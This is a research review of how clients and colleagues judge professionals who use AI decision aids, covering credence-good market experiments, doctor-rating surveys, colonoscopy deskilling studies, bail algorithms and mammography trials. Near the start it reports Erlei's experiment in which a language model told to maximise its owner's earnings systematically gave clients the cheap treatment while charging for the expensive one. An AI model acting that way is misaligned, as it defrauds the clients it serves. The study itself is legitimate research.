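A separate set of experiments tested whether clients trust experts who use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used markets with four experts and four clients who met only once. Every expert diagnosed every problem perfectly, so experts could not differ in ability, and the risk to clients was fraud. In the condition with no rules, an expert could give the cheap treatment for a big problem and charge for the expensive one. In a second condition, she could charge only for the treatment she gave. In a third, which Erlei calls liability, she had to solve the problem.

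In one comparison, clients faced either human experts or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model instructed to earn as much as possible for its human owner. Without rules, 66% of clients went to an expert when the experts were human, but only 44% to 50% did when the experts were models, depending on what data the model had seen. Under liability, 77% to 78% went to an expert in both cases.

The clients' caution was justified. Whenever the rules allowed it, the model gave the cheap treatment to clients with big problems, whereas only about 30% of the human experts intended to cheat at least one of their four clients. Without rules, a group of four clients earned 7.4 coins in total from human experts and at most 3.6 from models. They could have earned 6.4 by staying out.

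Clients were less careful when the prices looked honest. Under the second set of rules, a model that had seen the results of earlier human markets set prices that gave it the same profit from either treatment. Clients went to it about as often as to human experts (67% compared with 66%). The model still gave everyone the cheap treatment, and groups of clients ended up with 4.8 coins, compared with 8.6 in the human market.

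In the part closest to professional practice, human experts chose whether to hand their pricing and treatment decisions over to the model, and clients could see which experts had done so. Experts who did gave up the final say, which they would keep with a decision aid. Most experts handed the decisions over, and more did so when they could also choose the model's goal, such as maximising their own earnings or the joint earnings of expert and client.

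Erlei then showed 610 clients the experts' prices and choices. Some clients also learned what goal the model had, while others did not. Where there were no rules and every model had the goal of earning as much as possible for the expert, 70% of clients went to an expert if they didn't know the goal, and 56% if they did. Only 20% chose an expert who had kept the work herself when the goal was hidden, against 53% when it was visible. (The first figure is low partly because most experts had handed over and the model charged less.)

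When experts could choose the model's goal and clients could see it, 80% of clients went to an expert. Models that aimed for the highest joint earnings drew 58% of clients, up from 20% when the goals were hidden, while the share for models that served only the expert fell from 53% to 11%. Experts who had kept the work themselves also lost clients to the models with the friendlier goal. Clients reacted to whose interests the model served rather than to visible use of AI in itself, and they reacted less when the expert was liable for the result.

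All the experts in these markets were equally good at diagnosis, so none of this can be a competence penalty. It does show a kind of distrust that survey researchers could easily mistake for a competence penalty. Clients who suspect that an adviser's software exists to sell them things have a reason to go elsewhere, however skilled they think the adviser is. In Erlei's markets, that suspicion mattered least where the expert had to solve the problem. Disclosing the model's goal in those markets made no significant difference to how much clients earned.

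## The view that people object to handing over judgement

Clients in Erlei's markets cared less about whether an expert used software than about what the software was for. Another, similar explanation of the competence penalty is that clients accept the tool but dislike a professional who lets it decide. On this view, clients would think no less of a doctor who judges a scan herself before checking her opinion against the software, but much less of one who passes on the software's answer, even if both used the same program and reached the same diagnosis.

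On this view, a low rating would reflect disapproval of how the doctor worked, and would be little evidence of how accurate she is on her own. If a survey asks only about competence and trust, a respondent who thinks the doctor neglected her duty will probably rate her lower on those.

### Expertise, software or both

*Consumer reactions to professionals who use decision aids* (Palmeira and Spassova, 2015) reports three online experiments in which participants judged professionals who based their recommendations on their own expertise, a decision aid, or both. Some participants read about only one approach, and others could compare approaches. People reacted badly when the aid replaced the professional's judgement, but not when the professional combined the two. Those who could compare the combination with expertise alone preferred the combination.

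Seeing both descriptions probably helped, because people can then notice that one professional has everything the other has, plus a tool. Someone who reads a single advertisement has to guess what the software does and how much the doctor relies on it.

People also seem to expect better results when human judgement is combined with an algorithm. Participants in a study by Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) expected advice from such joint systems to be more accurate than advice from human experts or algorithms alone. Nurek and Kostopoulou describe older experiments by Eastwood, Snook and Luther in which people preferred human experts to a statistical formula, and methods that weigh all the available information to methods that use two or three facts. Those participants believed that doctors and judges decide in a fully rational way. But experts usually rely on only a few pieces of information,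 so people may be attached to an expert's own judgement partly because they overestimate how thorough it is.

People do not always prefer a combination of human and AI judgement, and their preference is a poor guide to how they behave. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2025), some people chose whether an expert, an algorithm or both would select the information behind the advice they received. Most preferred both, and the algorithm alone was the least popular option. But people randomly assigned to one of the three methods relied on the advice equally, whichever method they got. In *The impact of humans vs. AI recommendation on consumer reactions to products* (2025), people rated a joint recommendation from a top expert and an AI below a recommendation from either alone, though only for products whose quality buyers can check before they pay. Professional advice is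 a credence good, which means clients struggle to judge its quality even after they pay.

### Where the predictions differ

If people think less of doctors who use a decision aid because they see it as a sign of low skill, any sign that a doctor needed help should count against her. If they object instead to a doctor handing over her judgement, getting help should not lower their opinion of her as long as she still makes up her own mind.

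| What the doctor does | If people infer low skill | If people object to replaced judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a colleague | Lower rating | No change |
| Decides, then checks with software | Somewhat lower rating | No change |
| Consults software, then overrules it | Lower rating | No change |
| Lets the software decide | Lower rating | Lower rating |
| Uses software only for paperwork | No change | No change |

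Two of these rows have already been tested. Arkes and colleagues found that medical students rated doctors who overruled an aid below unaided doctors, which fits the view that people infer low skill. Reis and colleagues also found a penalty for doctors who use AI for paperwork, even though these doctors hand over no medical judgement. That result fits neither column.

### A colleague's advice and a computer's

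Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013), in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, tested the first row. In one experiment the doctor reached the diagnosis unaided, with a computerised aid, or after asking an expert colleague. Participants rated the unaided doctor significantly higher on several attributes than the doctor who used the computer, but not significantly higher than the doctor who asked a colleague. O'Reilly (2013), in *Patient respect drops when doctors diagnose with computer*, reports that the participants were college students and that using the computer lowered the doctor's ratings by roughly 10%, about as much as in earlier studies. Shaffer told him that people didn't mind a doctor not knowing the answer: "It was just the computerized piece that bothered them."

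This is the best evidence against the idea that any need for help makes a doctor look weak. It is weaker evidence against the idea that patients are judging skill, because they learn nothing about a doctor's skill from a consultation if good doctors consult specialists as often as poor ones do. Patients may well believe this about consulting colleagues but not about using computers. Outside medicine, asking for advice can count against people even when the adviser is human, according to research cited in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025).

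The result doesn't clearly support the view that people object to handing over judgement either, because a doctor who takes an expert colleague's advice has also let someone else decide. That view can explain why only the computer lowered the ratings if readers expect a doctor to question a colleague's advice but follow a machine's. Readers may also simply dislike computers in the consulting room. Shaffer guessed that the computer intrudes on the relationship between patient and doctor, whose attention seems to be elsewhere.

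The other two experiments looked for differences between raters. Attitudes to statistics did not predict how people felt about decision aids, so distrust of formulas is unlikely to be the cause. But people who thought their health depended mainly on themselves felt more positive about unaided care and more negative about care with an aid. They may see a program as something that neither they nor the doctor can influence, though the experiment shows only the association.

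Spassova and Palmeira have since found the same preference for human over machine advice among advisers judging their clients. *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) describes four experiments, each with about 180 to 300 participants who took the part of advisers. Those in the first had real experience of advising. Participants were less motivated to work with a client who had also consulted AI than with one who had also consulted another human adviser, and they rated the AI user as less competent and less warm. This held even when the client had used AI only for background information. No professional had handed over any judgement, so an objection to doing that can't be the reason. The researchers think advisers find it insulting to share a client with something they consider far less capable.

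Findings about blame also count against this view. Nurek and Kostopoulou list the experiments by Arkes and colleagues among those in which people put less blame for the result on a doctor who had followed an aid's wrong advice. If people thought that deferring to a program was a failure of duty, they should blame such a doctor more. They seem to think instead that responsibility moves to the software along with the decision.

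### How clinicians judge a colleague

Yang and colleagues tested the second row on clinicians. In August and September 2024 they surveyed 276 of them at two teaching hospitals of Johns Hopkins Medicine in Baltimore. Of these, 206 were physicians, including 28 still in training, and most of the others were physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each read one of three versions of a story in which a doctor sees a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug to lower blood sugar. The drug was the same in all three. One version did not mention AI. In another, the doctor used generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, as a primary tool in reaching the decision. In the third, she used it as "an additional level of verification".

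| Average rating | No AI mentioned | AI as a check | AI as the primary tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience (1 to 5 stars) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

These are large gaps. Using AI as the primary tool lowered the clinical skill rating by 36% of the scale's range, and using it as a check lowered it by 16%. When Reis and colleagues mentioned diagnostic AI to members of the public, competence ratings fell by about 5%. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but colleagues were no more forgiving than the public. Colleagues' opinions are also the ones that matter in Dai and Singh's signalling model. Tinglong Dai worked on both the model and this study.

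The difference in ratings between the two AI versions is the strongest support for the view that people object to handing over judgement. The tool and its recommendation were the same in both, but having the doctor decide first and use the software only as a check removed a little over half of the penalty to her skill rating. Her colleagues still rated her almost a full point lower than a doctor whose story didn't mention AI, even though she hadn't handed over her judgement. That is what one would expect if they saw even checking as a sign of weakness.

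The clinicians did see some use in the tool. On average, they rated generative AI's ability to help ensure an accurate assessment at 4.30 out of 7, and that of a version customised for Johns Hopkins at 4.96. Yang and colleagues conclude that clinicians "clearly perceive" the technology as beneficial, which is a generous reading of 4.30 on a scale whose midpoint is 4. A clinician who considers a tool only slightly useful has an ordinary reason to doubt a doctor who uses it as her primary one. The paper does not report whether clinicians who rated AI as more useful also penalised its users less.

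The clinical skill score averaged two answers, about how well the doctor managed the case and whether the new drug was appropriate. The two were so closely correlated that both almost certainly fell. So clinicians probably considered the same drug less appropriate for the same patient when AI had helped choose it. Neither an inference about skill nor an objection to deference explains that well, since the drug was equally suitable whether or not AI was used. The pattern looks more like a general bad impression that affected every answer.

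Yang and colleagues argue that AI use lowered the doctor's perceived skill, and that this lowered the other ratings. The skill score statistically accounts for about 85% of the fall in competence when AI was the primary tool. But the questions about skill and competence are nearly the same, and respondents answered them within minutes of each other. The survey had no question about whether the doctor had neglected her responsibility, so disapproval of that kind could show up only as a low mark for skill.

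The respondents were a convenience sample of clinicians who answered an unpaid invitation sent to a mailing list of roughly 4,000. Another 123 people, almost a third of those who started the survey, did not finish it. People with strong views on AI may have been more likely to take part, so the penalty may be a different size among clinicians in general. The difference between versions is more reliable because respondents were randomly assigned to them. Dropouts could have distorted it if one version had put off a particular kind of reader, but the final groups were nearly equal in size, at 90, 93 and 93. The study covered one health system and one routine case, at a time when generative AI was far weaker than it is now.

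### Who judges first

In the eye-clinic experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues, the penalty disappeared when the doctor formed her own opinion before looking at the AI's diagnosis. The researchers tested this because several participants in their first experiment had written that they wanted the doctor to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

Participants' reasons had little to do with the doctor's talent. They worried that a wrong suggestion would bias her, or that a tired doctor would pass it on without checking it. They preferred two independent opinions to one blended one. They also felt a doctor who looked at the AI's diagnosis alongside the images was more likely to ignore what was particular about their case. Agreement with statements about this averaged 3.46 out of 7 when she saw both together, against 2.93 without AI and 3.07 when she judged first. One participant found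 the AI reassuring, "but only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand".

Hopkins clinicians still penalised a doctor who used AI only as a check, while the German participants did not, and the reason is unclear. The German stories may have made the doctor's independence plainer, since she told the patient her opinion before turning to the software. The AI in those stories was a specialised tool for reading images, which may sound more respectable than a general-purpose chatbot. Clinicians may also hold one another to a stricter standard, or feel some of the resentment that Spassova and Palmeira describe among advisers. Giving both audiences the same story in an experiment could separate these possibilities.

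### How much it matters who decides

Researchers who vary several features of medical AI at once have reached different conclusions about how much it matters who makes the decision. In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) showed 3,030 people in Germany descriptions of hospital AI that differed in reliability, transparency, cost and autonomy (how far the system decides without a human). People preferred systems that work with doctors, but autonomy explained at most 1.3% of the variation in their answers, compared with up to 4% for transparency and 10.5% for reliability.

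Kühne and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ploug and colleagues in which about 1,000 Danes chose between imaginary hospitals. The feature that mattered most was whether physicians had ultimate responsibility for diagnosis and treatment planning. This result isn't strictly comparable with the German one, because how much a feature matters in such a study depends on how widely the researchers vary it, and because a doctor can be responsible for a diagnosis without having made it. The German sample is larger and drawn at random from the population, which is a reason to trust it more on what the public thinks, but neither experiment asked about the skill of a particular doctor.

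People do avoid software that replaces the professional completely. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment by Longoni and colleagues in which 40% of participants signed up for a free stress diagnosis from a clinician, but only 26% did for one from a computer, although both groups had the same information about accuracy. When a doctor uses the software, however, aversion does not rise steadily with the software's role. In Chen and Cui's experiment, extensive use of AI lowered the intention to seek help only slightly more than moderate use did. If people minded mainly how much the doctor handed over, that difference should have been larger, unless "moderate" use in choosing treatments already sounded like too much.

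Sometimes people want the doctor to defer. In Nurek and Kostopoulou's British experiment, the more worried participants were about the symptoms, the more they preferred a doctor who ordered the test that a program recommended. Following the advice to order a non-invasive test raised satisfaction by an estimated 8 or so points out of 100 among people who were not worried at all, and by about 30 among those who were very worried. Nurek and Kostopoulou think that participants were rating how thorough and safe the doctor was. The program had suggested one more thing to rule out, so a doctor who agreed was doing more for the patient. When a program supplies the diagnosis, by contrast, it can seem to let the doctor do less.

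If so, people object largely because they expect worse care, and their objection is partly a prediction about how well professionals perform with AI. Schaffernak and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on incorrect AI advice if they had made their own assessment first. They also warn that working this way takes longer and that some doctors may see it as a threat to their autonomy. Judging first doesn't guarantee a better answer, either. Almog's image labellers all chose a category before they saw the AI's choice, and on average they still did worse than if they had accepted its answer every time. Where the software is that much better than the professional, a client who insists on the professional's independent judgement may be asking for a less accurate service.

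## Whether professionals who use decision aids are less able

In Erlei and Meub's laboratory market, able experts rented the decision aid less often than less able ones. Few researchers have checked whether working professionals behave the same way. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the patient's bowel with a camera. Unlike most professionals, endoscopists have a widely accepted performance score. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Many endoscopists now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them.

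An endoscopist may use this software because she wanted it or because her hospital switched it on. Once it is running, she can follow it or ignore it. A patient can infer different things about her skill in each case.

### Who chooses to use the software

A hospital in Melbourne made such software available for all planned colonoscopies in July 2023, and its doctors differed in how much they used it. In *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy*, Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues (2026) studied how the AI affected detection rates. They also reported how well seven doctors had done in the six months before it arrived, grouped by how much they later used it. The table gives these earlier figures.

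| Later use of the AI | Doctors | Colonoscopies | Detection rate | Adenomas per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 226 | 64.2% | 0.90 |
| In 50% to 99% of procedures | 4 | 393 | 29.0% | 1.15 |
| Never | 1 | 17 | 23.6% | 0.29 |

The two doctors who always used the AI had by far the highest detection rate before they had it, and the one who never used it had the lowest. If anything, the stronger doctors used the AI more, the opposite of the laboratory result. Differences between their patients don't explain the whole gap, because in screening and surveillance colonoscopies alone, the constant users had found adenomas in 78% of patients and the frequent users in 47%.

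But these are only seven doctors, and the non-user's 17 colonoscopies are compatible with a true detection rate between about 7% and 50%. The last column is also hard to reconcile with the detection rates. If the frequent users found adenomas in 29% of patients and 1.15 per patient overall, they found an average of about four in each patient in whom they found any, compared with 1.4 for the constant users. Perhaps a few patients had a great many, or one of the figures is wrong. Taken at face value, the count suggests that the frequent users were better at finding adenomas than the constant users. The grouping also depends on nurses' memories of how often each doctor had used the software.

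The Melbourne pattern would make sense if keen doctors both look more carefully and try new tools. AI use would then be a sign of diligence, as some focus-group patients assumed when they thought better of doctors who used it.

The evidence on other workers points mildly in the same direction. In *The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities among Workers* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked official records to a survey of Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists and legal professionals. Workers who had used ChatGPT had less experience than those who had not, but had earned slightly more even before it was available. Earnings are only a rough guide to ability, and men, who tend to earn more, were also more likely to use ChatGPT. Workers who had used it had also not necessarily used it to make professional decisions. Still, the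 result does not support the idea that weaker workers were the first to use ChatGPT.

At least in colonoscopy, experience is an unreliable guide to ability, and earnings may be a better one. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that at a hospital in China, endoscopists with at least ten years' experience had 39% higher odds of detecting an adenoma than those with five years or less. But *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reported that in Norway, doctors who had done fewer than 1,000 colonoscopies found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 32% of patients, compared with 28% for more experienced doctors. Inexperienced doctors may overestimate the size of polyps, though, and the two groups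 had somewhat different patients. So even if younger doctors adopt AI more readily, as younger Danish workers did, we still won't know whether adopters are weaker.

### When the hospital supplies it

The doctors in Zhang and colleagues' study had no real choice about using AI. From November 2021, every endoscopy system in their hospital had it, and staff switched it on at the start of each working day. In Bayes' rule, a and b were therefore both 1, so a patient could infer nothing about a doctor's ability from her use of AI.

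The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a lottery to decide which of its facilities would receive AI colonoscopy devices. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, 42 facilities received them between October 2022 and February 2023, and researchers compared these with 97 that did not. Before then, doctors at the 42 facilities had found adenomas in 50.7% of colonoscopies, and doctors at the others in 51.8%. A veteran who took the device as a sign of a weaker doctor would have been reacting to a difference of about one percentage point.

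VA doctors could still decide how much to use the devices. In a survey of 124 of them, about three quarters said they used the AI in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies. The researchers had no record of which procedures involved the AI, so they couldn't determine whether the remaining quarter had been better or worse at detection to begin with.

Most employers don't decide at random whether to buy software. A hospital might buy AI because its results are poor, or because it is rich and already attracts good doctors. Doctors who use AI could then differ in ability from doctors at other workplaces who don't, even if no doctor chose whether to use it. To infer anything about a doctor's ability from the software, a patient would have to know something about why the hospital bought it.

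### What overriding the advice reveals

When all professionals have the aid, observers can still see how each one uses it. Weitzner's model predicts that some low-skill workers will override an algorithm to look skilled. In practice, overrides are a sign of skill only if they improve on the advice, and whether they do varies a good deal between professions.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied in bail hearings did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of them did no better than if they had chosen at random, much like Almog's image labellers when they rejected more of the AI's answers. The judges worked in one American city and saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the US National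 Bureau of Economic Research. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020. Overrides are hard to check because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to deal with this.

A small minority of the judges did beat the algorithm, but a single override is very weak evidence that a judge in that court is one of them. If a tenth of judges override well, they would have to override nine times as often as the rest before an override was as likely to come from one of them as from another judge. Colleagues who admire the independence of a judge who ignores the score will therefore usually be admiring someone who does not beat the algorithm.

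This evidence is about how well judges predict misconduct, but judges also have other aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that higher risk scores led to longer felony sentences. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), describing the same work, notes that judges in Virginia were lenient with young defendants who had high scores. A judge who does this because she thinks young offenders deserve another chance might predict misconduct less well without being a worse judge.

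College advisers seem to have more success when they depart from the software. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, analysed records from a trial at Georgia State University in which advisers had a program that flagged students at risk. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with the 520 students in the trial programme and logged what they did from a list of 20 actions, such as sending a student to career counselling. The researchers tested whether an adviser's choice of action was related to how the student later fared, after allowing for everything an algorithm could have known. If it was, the adviser had probably acted on something missing from the data. They found such a relationship for five kinds of action, which made up about two thirds of all the actions advisers took. The advisers' notes mentioned money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances.

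Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it, because an adviser could notice that a student was in trouble and respond in a way that did no good. They also note that the historical risk scores were unavailable, so they couldn't measure how often advisers contradicted the program. Still, the study suggests that advisers might have more to add than judges because they talked to the same students repeatedly, while the program had only administrative records.

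Lee and colleagues describe a study that also favours the professionals. Workers who screen calls to a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow the software when it showed a wrong risk score, although they needed a supervisor's approval to override it, so they evidently noticed some of the errors. In Kentucky, however, judges were more likely to override a recommendation and set harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for otherwise comparable white defendants.

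In Lee and colleagues' own experiment, admissions officers at a selective American university read 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers had built two equally accurate models, which gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and randomly chose which model's score the officer would see. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. An officer who decides independently of the score under these conditions is doing what all her colleagues do, so this doesn't mark her as more or less able than them.

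Professionals also have reasons other than self-doubt to follow advice. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a reform that gave bail judges algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. She argues that judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame if things go wrong. That protection is useful to good and poor judges alike. Doctors could have the same motive, since people blame them less for errors made while following an aid. If so, a habit of following the advice would be weak evidence about their skill.

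### Whether use erodes ability

Even if users and non-users start out equally able, users could become less able by relying on the software. The competence penalty would then be accurate for doctors who have used a tool for some time, but not for those who have just started.

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, using it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before it was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The comparison left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

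The doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) that remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Other experiments they cite make this plausible. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. In another, mammogram readers missed more when they expected computer support.

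The doctors did not choose the AI, and the researchers compared each group of procedures with the same doctors' earlier work, so differences between doctors who choose to use AI and those who don't can't explain the result. Changes in the patients might, because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists. The new patients were slightly younger, and the researchers adjusted for age only by separating those under 60 from the rest. The doctors were also much busier, and endoscopists find less when they are tired. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first.

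The colonoscopies done with AI in the second period make it more likely that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found without any help a few months earlier. In a trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors to about 34% if nothing else had changed. Perhaps their skills had faded so much that even the AI could not make up for it, though three months would be a short time for that to happen. A difference in patients is at least as likely.

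Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points out that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. She thought it unclear whether patients in the second period were randomly chosen to be examined without AI, and noted that the doctors' overall detection rate of 25.7% was low compared with the American target of 35%. The rate fell by 2.9 percentage points among the 14 male doctors and 15.1 among the five female doctors, and it fell most at the two centres with the best earlier results. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, whatever happens in between. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient, which matter most for cancer, did not change.

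Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on the Polish study, tried to settle the matter in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table compares the two studies. The Polish figures are adenoma detection rates, and the Norwegian ones count patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes along each row can be compared between the studies.

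| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, once exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (19) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after the AI was removed as before it was introduced. Three got worse and three got better. In the raw figures, the inexperienced doctors kept some of their improvement, but it disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy. The three with the lowest initial rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The results make a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, though the study could have missed a smaller loss.

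Pedersen and colleagues think the studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Skill might dip while a doctor relies on the software and recover afterwards. The results from Japan don't fit this explanation very well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a centre for three years in which half of the rooms had AI and half did not, so its doctors were also still exposed to the software. Their detection rate in the rooms without AI did not fall. Doctors who had been good detectors got better even without the AI, and the weaker ones stayed about the same.

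The Japanese study could have missed a loss of skill because, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors may improve over three years whether or not they use AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise enthusiastic editorial, notes that the research team included people who had developed the software. The studies may also conflict because they counted different things. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so whatever they lost was probably the ability or patience to find small ones, and the Norwegian measure excludes the smallest polyps.

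Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the loss of skill, but that people who use AI should know about the risk. That seems right for colonoscopy, but there is hardly any evidence of lost skill in other medical work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one.

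Even if the Polish figure is correct and every regular user loses 6 points, the differences between doctors would still be larger. Before they adopted AI, the four Polish centres had detection rates ranging from 21.7% to 39.7%. A patient who could choose a centre would have gained far more by picking the best one than by avoiding doctors who used AI.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study seems to compare the unaided skill of doctors who choose a decision aid with that of doctors who decline it, except for the handful of doctors in Melbourne, only one of whom declined. The same gap exists for lawyers and financial advisers, who also lack an agreed measure of skill like the adenoma detection rate. Researchers have tested whether software helps doctors, and a few have tested whether it harms them, but they have treated differences in who wants it as a bias to remove from the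 data.

The VA may already have much of the data needed for a first answer. It has the detection rates of 269 doctors from before they had the AI, and 124 doctors have said how often they use it. If the researchers can match the survey answers to the doctors, they could compare the earlier rates of the 93 or so heavy users with those of the other 31. Assuming that doctors' rates typically differ from the average by about 10 points, this comparison could detect a gap of about 6 points between the groups. The comparison would leave out doctors who did not answer the survey, who may include some of those who dislike the software most.

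A better study would start before the software arrives. Researchers would ask every doctor in several hospitals to judge the same recorded cases without help, then make the tool available but optional and track each doctor's use through its logs. The first test would show whether the doctors who went on to use the tool had been stronger or weaker than the others. A second test a year later, again without help, would show whether they had lost ground. Testing without the aid matters more as AI spreads, because a doctor's published detection rate may partly reflect the software. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter by Oxford researchers, warns that software which adds tiny adenomas to a doctor's count may make the rate a poorer measure of quality.

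The doctors would also have to agree to take part. Those who avoid AI because they are sure of their own judgement might welcome having it tested, while those who avoid AI because they fear scrutiny would probably refuse. The study would then make doctors who avoid AI look more able than they are.

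## Whether clients of professionals with decision aids are better or worse served

Even if doctors who use decision aids are less able than those who don't, their patients may still get better care, because the aid may more than make up the difference.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists the comparisons that trials commonly make: doctors against a language model, doctors with a model against doctors without one, and a model alone against doctors with a model. Only the second comparison measures what doctors gain from the aid. In most of these trials, researchers decide at random who gets the aid, so the two groups are equally able on average. Outside a trial, doctors who want the aid may differ in ability from those who don't, so a patient choosing between them has to consider both that difference and the gain from the aid.

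### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard service or to one with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

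The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

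The women in the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI service no worse if the range stopped short of 20% more, so it narrowly met that standard. The difference in cancers found at screening is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.031). *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening found 5.1. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

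Some cancers would never have caused harm, and finding them raises the share detected at screening without helping anyone. This concern is usually about in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The improvement held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, so harmless growths probably don't explain most of it.

In the trial, AI replaced the second reader for lower-risk women, so the comparison was not between a radiologist and the same radiologist plus software. The result is more striking because fewer human readings did at least as well. A woman who expected worse care because her clinic used AI would have been mistaken. The results are for the whole service, so they don't show which radiologists gained.

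An older Danish study, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, suggests that an AI and a radiologist can find more cancers together than either does alone because they miss different ones. It covered 249,402 screenings and 2,033 cancers. The study set an AI to be about as sensitive as the first radiologist to read each mammogram, and the two found almost the same number of cancers, 1,292 and 1,291, but some of the cancers were different. Of the cancers that came to light only after screening, the AI had flagged 126 and the first radiologists 39.

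### Doctors answering test questions

Language models give a doctor an answer in words, often with reasons, and she has to decide whether to believe it. Studies of how much these answers help have had mixed results. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a randomised trial in which help from GPT-4 lowered the risk of harm in doctors' decisions on complex cases.

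Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors working in dermatology, most of them experienced. The doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw the answer and cited sources from a tool called CORA, and could change their answer.

The 46 doctors were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% after seeing CORA's answer. Of these doctors, 37 improved and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

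Based on the paper's counts, CORA alone was right on about 87.5% of the same 736 answers, so the doctors would have gained another 5 points by accepting everything it suggested. They missed most of this gain because they switched only 64% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right. Almog's image labellers also ended up less accurate than the AI advising them.

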